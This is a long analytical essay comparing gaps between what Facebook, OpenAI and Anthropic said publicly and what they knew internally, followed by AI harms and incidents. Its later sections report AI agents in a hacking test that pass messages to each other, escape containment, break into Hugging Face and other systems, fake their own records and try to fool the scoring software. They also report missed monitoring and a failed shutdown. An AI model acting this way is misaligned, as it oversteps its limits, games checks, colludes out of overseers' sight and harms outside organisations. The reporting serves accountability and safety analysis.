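6. Decide whether the public words state a fact, an opinion or a promise. An honest opinion can be wrong without being a lie, and a promise is dishonest from the start only if the speaker did not intend to keep it.

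Guy Rosen's figure for hate speech does not contradict the internal estimate, because his figure measured views while the estimate measured enforcement. Whether an executive received internal evidence before making a public statement can depend on a difference of hours. Zuckerberg published his denial that Facebook put profit over safety on 5 October 2021, and Béjar emailed him the BEEF survey results the same day. The survey was months older, but the email cannot prove that Zuckerberg had received the results before it arrived.

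### What Meta told Congress

Lawyers for school districts allege in a court filing, described by Insurance Journal, that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, despite the results of Project Mercury. According to TIME's report on the same filing, the Senate Judiciary Committee asked in writing in December 2020 whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls had "any correlation" with increased signs of depression, and the company answered "No."

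The paraphrase is about quantifying harm, while the original question is about finding a correlation, and the difference changes the verdict on the company's answer. Quantifying harm requires evidence of cause, which Meta could fairly say was incomplete. A correlation requires only a record of how much each girl uses the app and a questionnaire about her mood. Facebook had activity logs, and a year earlier its researchers had surveyed thousands of teenagers about their feelings, so the answer is hard to defend as a statement of what the company was able to find out.

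Project Mercury is not the best evidence against that answer, however. The slides date from September 2020, before the company gave its answer, but the pilot concerned people who stopped using Facebook for a week, and the passages the lawyers quote don't single out teenage girls. It is also unclear who wrote the answer and whether that person knew of the pilot. In a large company, one department can deny what another has found without anyone lying. The drafts of the answer, with their reviewers' names, would help settle this. Meta's spokesman said the plaintiffs' allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

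Zuckerberg's March 2021 statement to a House committee passes the fifth step more easily. He said he did not believe his platform harmed children, and the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had cited the Instagram research in a presentation to him the year before. The third and sixth steps are harder to satisfy. The slide about body image covered only some girls, and someone who had read the whole deck, with its more favourable answers, could sincerely have believed the product did more good than harm. A message in which Zuckerberg said otherwise would be much better evidence than the slide.

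A company can also mislead without making any false statement. In August 2021 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook whether its research had ever found that its products could harm young people's mental health. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company sent a six-page reply that did not include its own studies and said it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much. The claim about consensus may well have been true, but the senators had asked about Facebook's research, and anyone who later read the 2019 decks could see what the reply had left out.

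### XCheck and the Oversight Board

Facebook's account of its cross-check programme, or XCheck, comes closest to a fully documented gap between what a company said publicly and what it knew. The programme gave politicians, celebrities and other prominent users an extra review before the company removed their posts, and it exempted some of them from enforcement altogether. The Wall Street Journal, using Haugen's files, reported on 13 September 2021 that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Facebook had said publicly that its rules applied to everyone, but in a confidential 2019 review its own staff compared that claim with the company's practice and wrote, "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly."

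The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that Facebook set up and funds to review its content decisions, asked about cross-check while it considered Donald Trump's suspension. In June 2021 Facebook told the Board that the programme applied to only "a small number of decisions". The 5.8 million users in the programme were about 0.2% of Facebook's roughly 2.8 billion monthly users, and the number of users does not show how many decisions were affected, so the statement was not clearly false.

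Facebook gave up that defence within weeks. In a transparency report on 21 October, the Board wrote that the company had not been "fully forthcoming". According to the Board, Facebook admitted that it should not have used the phrase, but said the number seemed small to teams that handle millions of decisions a day. The Board also objected that Facebook had not mentioned cross-check when it referred the Trump case, even though Facebook had asked for advice about political leaders' accounts.

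The Board's report came only 38 days after the Journal's story, and judging Facebook's account of XCheck didn't require settling a scientific question. Outsiders are still arguing about Project Mercury six years after the pilot, mainly because they need to know whether its method was sound.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented AI case concerns the agreements that put departing OpenAI employees' shares at risk. On 18 May 2024, the day after Vox described them, Altman wrote on X, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later, Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his statement. They included incorporation documents for the entity that handled employees' equity, which let OpenAI take back vested equity or block its sale. These bore Altman's signature, dated 10 April 2023. AIWI summarises Vox's finding as evidence that senior leaders, including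 Altman, knew of the terms and had approved them.

The papers cover the same subject as the post and predate it by a year. The signature proves that Altman had them, but not that he read every clause, since chief executives sign many long documents that their lawyers have drafted. It is also unclear whether by "this" he meant that the clause existed or that staff were using it to press people to sign. The signed papers are strong evidence against the claim that he did not know the clause existed, but weaker evidence against the claim that he did not know how staff were using it.

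Other documents show that at least one of Altman's senior colleagues knew about the practice. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested equity. Correspondence between Kwon and Altman about such departures could show whether Altman also knew.

OpenAI also told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. That can be true even if the threat to cancel it worked, because people who sign under threat give the company no reason to carry it out. AIWI cites an estimate on the forum LessWrong that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. The agreements forbade signers to mention that the agreements existed, so the people who knew the terms best could not reveal them. This is a general weakness of the checklist, because a company can sometimes use a contract to keep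 the second text hidden.

In August 2024 the Office of Senator Warren (2024) made a broader accusation in a letter to Altman about the "discrepancy" between his public comments and OpenAI's reported conduct. One of these comments was his statement to the Senate that it was vital for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including tests before release. If OpenAI rushed its tests, Altman may be a hypocrite, but that would not make his statement false, because it was a recommendation.

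A footnote to the letter contains a better comparison, between OpenAI's March 2022 description of risk analysis before deployment as part of its standard practice and Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India the same year. Even so, the test does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement, since someone may have analysed the risks without getting the safety board's approval. Microsoft's denial of the test is easier to judge because it concerned a specific event, but it is still unknown whether the people who issued it knew it was wrong.

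### The 20% computing pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

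Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist who covers AI, quotes a former OpenAI employee who wrote of the company's safety procedures in general, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it."

If OpenAI had spread the pledged 20% evenly over four years, the team would have received 5% a year, or about 4% in the ten months it existed. The team never got close to 20%, but that doesn't show that OpenAI was behind schedule. The refused requests are stronger evidence that it was, because a company on schedule would have had less reason to turn them down.

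The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 equalled one year's use, and use then doubled every year, the company would use 15 times that amount over the four years. The pledge would come to about 1.3% of the total.

The allegation fails at the sixth step as evidence of a gap between what OpenAI said publicly and what it knew internally. Fortune's sources described what happened after the announcement. Their accounts could prove that OpenAI broke its promise, but not that its leaders were insincere when they made it. Proving insincerity would require an internal plan or message from mid-2023. Records of which teams used which chips could settle whether OpenAI kept to any reasonable schedule.

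Anthropic has since published a figure that would be easier to audit. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, the company said about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. An auditor would know the period and the total to check. But one week may not be typical, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research.

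### What the law counts as misleading

Haugen's lawyers went to the SEC because US securities law can apply to gaps between a company's public statements and its internal knowledge. The law covers false statements and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading, but only if the fact in question is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) made materiality depend on how likely the event is and how large it would be. A 2% chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, so a company can't dismiss the risk as immaterial merely because it is unlikely.

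Investors who sue for fraud must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Internal documents help them most in proving this. Their case also depends on the kind of statement.

| Kind of statement | Example | Usual treatment in US securities law |
|---|---|---|
| Specific fact | Facebook's claim that cross-check applied to "a small number of decisions" | Unlawful if it misleads investors on something material |
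| Vague praise | An OpenAI spokesperson's remark to Obsolete that its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" | Usually too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on |
| Opinion | Zuckerberg's belief that his platform did not harm children | Misleading if the speaker did not hold it, or left out facts that undermine its apparent basis |
| Prediction | Anthropic's warning that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" | Often protected, with an exception for initial offerings |
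| Risk described as hypothetical | Facebook's warning that others might misuse its users' data | Misleading if the company knows that it has already happened |

The examples illustrate types of wording. Several of the speakers were not addressing investors, and securities law covers only statements connected with the purchase or sale of securities. Lying to Congress is a separate crime, which requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false. The Oversight Board could criticise Facebook for misleading it but could not impose a penalty.

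The last row of the table comes from a case that Facebook settled in 2019. It paid $100 million over SEC charges that for more than two years it had presented the misuse of user data as only a possibility, despite knowing that a developer had passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the charges.

Haugen's complaints had no comparable result. In the three years after she filed them, the SEC announced no enforcement action against the company over them. The agency rarely explains why it drops an inquiry, so its silence doesn't show that her complaints were wrong. In November 2021 Ohio's attorney general made a similar argument in a lawsuit on behalf of a state pension fund, claiming that the company had misled investors about the harm its products did.

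OpenAI's whistleblowers filed their own SEC complaint in July 2024, and AIWI reports that nobody has disclosed whether the agency acted on it. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements banned criticism without exempting reports to the SEC, and required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding such reports, so an official can check the allegation by comparing the agreements with the rule, without having to prove what Altman knew. That makes it even easier to check than a gap between a public statement and an internal document.

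Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't sue over a forecast if the company identified it as one and added meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The Act excludes initial public offerings, so a company can't rely on it there, though courts may still find that specific warnings prevented a forecast from misleading anyone. Investors who buy shares in an offering also don't have to prove that the company knew of an error in its registration statement, the document it files with the SEC before selling shares, so the fifth step of the checklist doesn't apply to a claim against the company.

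These rules became important for AI when Anthropic prepared to go public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes an initial public offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, so the exception applies.

### Extinction risk in a share offering

The State of AI argued in September 2026 that Anthropic had risked little by talking about extinction, because doing so set the company apart from its competitors. Discussing it in a document that the company's officers and directors sign and file with the SEC is more serious.

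Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the filing, the danger would be greatest if people misused, copied or weaponised the systems or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic acknowledged the same concern "within our organization".

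Anthropic's leaders had said much the same in public. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that in September 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI leading to very bad outcomes at 25%. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the extinction risk on social media, under his own name. The gap is therefore much narrower than it was at Facebook, where researchers recorded harm in confidential slides while executives reassured the public. A leaked memo in which Anthropic's managers said they feared a catastrophe would reveal little that they had not already said in public.

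The filing also avoids the fault for which the SEC penalised Facebook, which was presenting a problem that had already occurred as merely hypothetical. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic states in the first of its 88 risk factors that its models "have in the past behaved" in unintended and misaligned ways, including by taking harmful actions that nobody had directed.

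Jacob Coxon's resignation posts raised the still-disputed question of how candid Anthropic is about the size of the danger. The quantity of warnings doesn't answer it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, about four and a half times the length of Meta's when it went public. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

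That criticism is reasonable, but the checklist can't confirm it. A statement that AI could pose an existential risk is compatible with a probability of either 0.1% or 25%, so no internal forecast would contradict it. If Anthropic published a number, or called the risk very low, an insider with a dated survey of staff forecasts could test the claim.

Securities law is also badly suited to this question, because it protects people as investors. A 10% chance of becoming worthless would lower the expected value of a $74 share, the middle of Anthropic's price range, by $7.40. Any investor would want to know about that risk if it came from a lawsuit. But human extinction would make every other investment worthless too. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. The risk therefore gives an investor no financial reason to prefer another company, though it may be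 a reason to oppose Anthropic.

Smaller disasters and the quality of a company's safeguards do affect that choice. Anthropic told investors that it may not find enough insurance for a catastrophic incident, according to Nolan. In the draft that Reuters saw in September, it wrote that models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An insider could check these statements against internal records. If the records showed that Anthropic's researchers had concluded by then that certain safety tests no longer worked at all, "significant limitation" might be too mild, since the draft and the records would concern the same tests at the same time.

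Outsiders can make some comparisons without an insider. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* compares the draft that Anthropic sent the SEC confidentially on 1 June with the public version, looking for changes that SEC staff may have requested, though some changes will reflect new events or the company's own choices. The September draft contained warnings that models might resist shutdown and engage in something like blackmail, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* found both still in the October filing.

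Safety commitments can be checked in the same way. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, OpenAI committed to publishing safety evaluations of its most advanced, or "frontier," models. According to Obsolete, it later released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the safety report, in which it called the product a frontier model. Both the commitment and the report were public. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, it said the model was not a frontier model. The dispute then shifted to what counts as a frontier model, which OpenAI had largely left itself to define.

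Companies can also change a commitment before they break it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework no longer promised tests on models specially trained for dangerous tasks such as bioengineering, and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly accuses Anthropic of weakening its safety policy without saying so plainly, including by dropping a commitment to plan for pauses. Anyone with the old and new versions can check what a company removed and whether it announced the change, but they would need the company's internal records to find out whether staff carried out the remaining tests.

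## AI harms and incidents that have already happened

AI's critics can now cite evidence from real use as well as test results and forecasts. Since 2025, families have sued over the deaths of chatbot users, OpenAI has published figures on users in distress, and AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers. Much of this evidence resembles the Facebook records and has some of the same weaknesses.

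### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of serious mental trouble in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these estimates into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
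|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one group, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

Instagram's researchers asked users about their experiences, whereas OpenAI looked for conversations that matched written descriptions of each problem. Outside clinicians had reviewed these descriptions. OpenAI's method doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it requires inferring a person's state of mind from text, so it could flag a novelist asking about a suicidal character and miss a person who hides their intentions.

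Errors matter more when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 users discuss planning suicide, and the software finds eight of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 18 people, 10 of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false positives and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It does not say whether it corrected the percentages for these errors.

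The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been in distress anyway, and some may have got useful advice. Much depends on how the chatbot replied. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in ordinary use, but it gives no starting rate, so outsiders can't calculate how many people got a bad answer. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% of replies unsatisfactory if the old rate was 10%, but only 0.35% if it was 1%.

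OpenAI published scores for test conversations chosen because models tend to fail them. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 77% of the tests on suicide and self-harm, but only 27% of those on other mental health problems such as psychosis and mania. The updated version scored 91% and 92%. In publishing these scores, OpenAI admitted that the earlier model handled most of the hard conversations about these other problems badly by the company's own standards, although the 27% score does not measure performance in ordinary use.

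Software graded those tests. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o. Reviewers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so any score depends partly on who does the grading.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected in the New York Times that the company had given no figures for earlier months. Without them, readers can't tell whether the problem is growing. Still, OpenAI published its estimates itself, while the public learned of Instagram's figures from a leak.

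### The lawsuits over deaths

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. In November 2025, relatives and users filed seven more suits against the company, four over suicides and three over delusions that ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced.

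The Raines' main evidence is their son's conversations, which they found after he died. A chat log is in one way better evidence than anything in the Instagram decks, because it records exactly what the user wrote and what the product replied. The parents also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If so, the company's systems had detected the danger, though its employees may not have known about it.

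OpenAI denies causing the death, arguing that Adam Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides' descriptions of the log could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and give dangerous information in another. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

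The boy's death and his conversations with ChatGPT are established facts, and OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can be unreliable in long conversations. The claim that ChatGPT caused his death is still an allegation. A court would have to consider what else was happening in his life and what he would probably have done without the chatbot, which an experiment can't determine for one person.

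The early evidence came from the boy's ChatGPT account and from published documents, not from OpenAI's private files. For example, his parents compared successive versions of the company's public rules for its models, and they argue that it loosened the rules on suicide before he died. The most useful internal records would be tests of long conversations from before the launch of GPT-4o, the model he used, with the names of the people who saw the results.

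### Meta's rules for chatbots

The closest AI equivalent to a Haugen document came from Meta. In August 2025 Reuters published details of a leaked rulebook of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The behaviour it treated as acceptable included engaging a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". According to the rulebook, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. Haugen had given her files to the same reporter, Jeff Horwitz, in 2021.

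Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were mistaken and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The rulebook is much stronger evidence of what Meta permitted than a survey slide is of what Instagram does to its users, because it records what the company approved and no one has to prove cause and effect. Meta's approval is hard to explain away by calling the passages inconsistent with policy, since they appeared in the document that set the policy. But the rulebook does not show how often the conversations it permitted took place or whether they injured anyone. Investigators would need a sample of chats with children to determine that.

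### Zoë Hitzig and the comparison with Facebook

Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models, resigned on 9 February 2026 over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. Two days later, the New York Times published her essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit."

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises Hitzig's argument that advertising gives OpenAI a reason to exploit what people tell ChatGPT. In her view, people tell it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they think it has no ulterior motive. She compared OpenAI to Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, promises that did not last. Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its principles, but worried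 that later ones would not, because the business was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules".

According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, OpenAI promised to label advertisements and not to let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig made a forecast and did not accuse the company of breaking that promise. She based the forecast on one earlier case, and a different company could behave differently. But outsiders can test it far more easily than a forecast of extinction, by comparing OpenAI's advertising rules from year to year. An auditor could also check whether users who see advertisements get different answers from those who don't.

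Her argument also applies to the emotional attachment that OpenAI measured. A company that sells advertising usually earns more when people use its product more, so OpenAI could profit from the reliance it says it is trying to reduce. Hitzig suggested binding independent oversight, a trust with a legal duty to protect users' data, or using profits from some customers to pay for others' access.

### The attack on Hugging Face

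The AI incidents of 2026 have no close parallel in the Facebook files. OpenAI's agents did things nobody had asked them to do and harmed another company.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the incident. The company had detected an intruder in part of its systems, removed it and reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It determined that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model was used or who was running it. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked requests to help analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a freely available model instead.

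Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. According to Simon Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company found out when its staff, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had not given them internet access and had meant to keep most of them apart. But the agents left one another messages in an internal service that supplied software, and used weaknesses in the same service to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the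 attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents gave up or refused to take part after recognising that the attack was wrong, while others recognised that it was probably unauthorised and carried on.

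In July OpenAI said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR, working with Redwood Research, later concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring software worked. The models had already worked out how to reconstruct the hidden text, but they believed that the software would read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's software did not check how they had obtained the answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

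The August reports also established that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who responded did not know about the message board, and they rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The agents regained internet access on 8 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

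OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true but somewhat flattering, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. More importantly, OpenAI admits that it had monitoring for many of its training runs but had not switched it on for these tests.

METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR did not check OpenAI's separate account, and it had to use unreliable AI agents to read more than 1,000 very long records. In about 7% of the records it evaluated, agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run. METR also disclosed that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. A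 reader can rely on its main findings, but they don't establish whether OpenAI's managers acted responsibly.

The damage was real but limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models.

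### Other incidents, and how to count them

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations' systems. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection left open in the test environment, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find an unknown flaw. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Others may therefore have gone unnoticed, so the lack of reported cases before 2026 is weak evidence that none occurred.

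Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two outside testers found the companies' models trying to break into other parties' systems, sometimes successfully. One of the testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agents accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency that runs the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The phrase "Medicare breach" suggests more than is publicly known, because the site reports statistics and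 is not a database of patients' records.

The next day OpenAI confirmed that 53 images supplied by ChatGPT users had ended up on public image-hosting sites. It also said that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the SEC. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI did not consider these interactions breaches. The image case differs from the others because it affected ordinary users who had nothing to do with a hacking test.

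Mills reported a much larger number on 26 September. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm. The total included failed attempts, and some incidents came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

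Counts like this depend heavily on how an incident is defined. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where escape was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, 141,000 runs would produce about 2,100 attempts. Anthropic's review of 141,000 earlier test runs found three incidents involving outside organisations. The figures come from different models and tests, but they show how a company could truthfully report either thousands of incidents or a handful. Instagram's survey had a similar problem because its headline figure combined unwanted sexual advances with crashing apps.

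According to IBTimes UK, a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of the cases public. No court has tested the allegation, and the figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. If OpenAI did give that number, investigators can compare it with the company's public reports without having to decide how dangerous the models were.

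### Who brought the facts out

| Event | First made public by | Confirmed or admitted | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of distress among ChatGPT users | OpenAI | OpenAI found such signs | The true number; whether ChatGPT made anyone worse |
| Adam Raine's death | His parents, in court | The death; weaker safeguards in long conversations | That ChatGPT caused it |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Reuters, from a leak | The document is genuine | How often chatbots behaved as it allowed |
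| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents did it; OpenAI missed earlier signs | Whether OpenAI broke the law |
| Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic | Anthropic's models did it | Whether similar cases went unnoticed |
| Access to the Australian website | Australia's prime minister | OpenAI's agents reached non-public files | What the agents did with them |
| Tens of thousands of incidents | Unnamed sources | Some individual cases | The total and how serious most cases were |

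Leakers supplied the Meta rulebook and the report of tens of thousands of incidents, and reporters later saw the emails in which two OpenAI employees had warned about monitoring before the July attack. The other main facts came from victims, developers and outside evaluators. Victims of an intrusion don't need an insider to prove that it happened, because it leaves evidence on their computers, but a teenager who feels worse after using Instagram has no comparable record.

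Victims can only report what they notice, however, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of it only from Anthropic. Such disclosures deserve some credit, but they leave the developer to decide what to look for and when to tell anyone. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the July attack only after Hugging Face had gone public, so it is impossible to know how soon OpenAI would have done so otherwise.

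METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to independent investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A log with agreed definitions would also let people tell whether incidents are becoming more frequent or companies are just looking harder.

### What the incidents prove about earlier warnings

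The incidents confirm AI insiders' warnings that agents can pursue a goal in unauthorised ways, even when they recognise that they are probably exceeding their instructions, and that a leading developer's containment can fail without its staff noticing for days. The 2024 Right to Warn letter had listed loss of control of autonomous systems among its risks. William Saunders had warned the Senate about systems that could hide misbehaviour, and the July agents did try to falsify their own records, although they were trying to fool the scoring software rather than the people at OpenAI.

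OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that today's models could cause a loss of control. On this reading, the most worrying part is that the agents divided up the work, persuaded one another to continue and looked for ways to alter the evidence. More capable agents might do the same and be much harder to detect. Some AI executives and safety researchers told Mills they had little confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because models find methods that people have not thought of.

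In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the institute, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering that "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She argues that talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) also blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. OpenAI's own results give this view some support. The company found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

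Khlaaf is right about the safeguards, but her reading is less reassuring than it may seem, because a company that neglects basic precautions with today's models may also neglect them with more dangerous ones. Her reading also doesn't fully explain the failed shutdown of 20 September, which happened after OpenAI had tightened its security. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, much faster than the earlier 11 days, but the training run continued for at least two more hours.

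The incidents are not evidence that extinction is likely under either reading. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the two companies stopped them after noticing the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero" in November, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). He runs a business built on openly shared models, and being the victim of one attack gives him no special knowledge of that probability.

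How much the attack should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it would have been even if AI were going to stay under control. Suppose an observer had put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at 10%, and thought an attack like July's 90% likely by now if a catastrophe was coming. If she thought careless testing made such an attack 60% likely even in a safe world, her estimate should rise only to about 14%. If she thought it only 15% likely in a safe world, her estimate should rise to 40%. These numbers are invented, but people who agree on every fact in the August reports can reasonably disagree this much about what those facts imply.

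The Right to Warn letter did not mention people in a mental health crisis confiding in a chatbot. The deaths over which families have sued resemble the harms in Haugen's files more closely than anything the letter's signatories predicted.

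## How courts and statutes treat past harm and future danger

Adam Raine's parents could sue OpenAI because their son had died. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter could not sue, since nobody can claim damages for a disaster that hasn't happened. Legislators have since given AI employees some ways to act before anyone gets hurt. These work much better when a company has broken a written rule than when an employee only fears what a model might do.

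### What an injury lawsuit requires

A person who sues for negligence has to prove two things, each to the standard of more likely than not: that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure injured her. Platforms' internal research can help with both. An experiment such as Project Mercury is evidence that a product can cause the kind of injury she describes, and a dated slide is evidence that the company knew of the danger and should have acted. But research on other people can't show that the product injured her. To prove that, she needs her medical history, records of her use and witnesses who knew her.

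A forecast describes harm that has not yet injured anyone. The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about a credit agency that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court let those people claim damages. It rejected the damages claims of the other 6,332 because the false alerts had never left TransUnion's files, and the risk that the agency might send them out later did not count as an injury.

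Courts can also order a company to stop something before it does harm, but federal courts require a threat that is imminent or at least substantial. Someone who sued Anthropic over Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would have to show that Anthropic's models in particular threatened her and that an order against one company would reduce the danger, and the estimate doesn't support either claim.

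### The Los Angeles verdict

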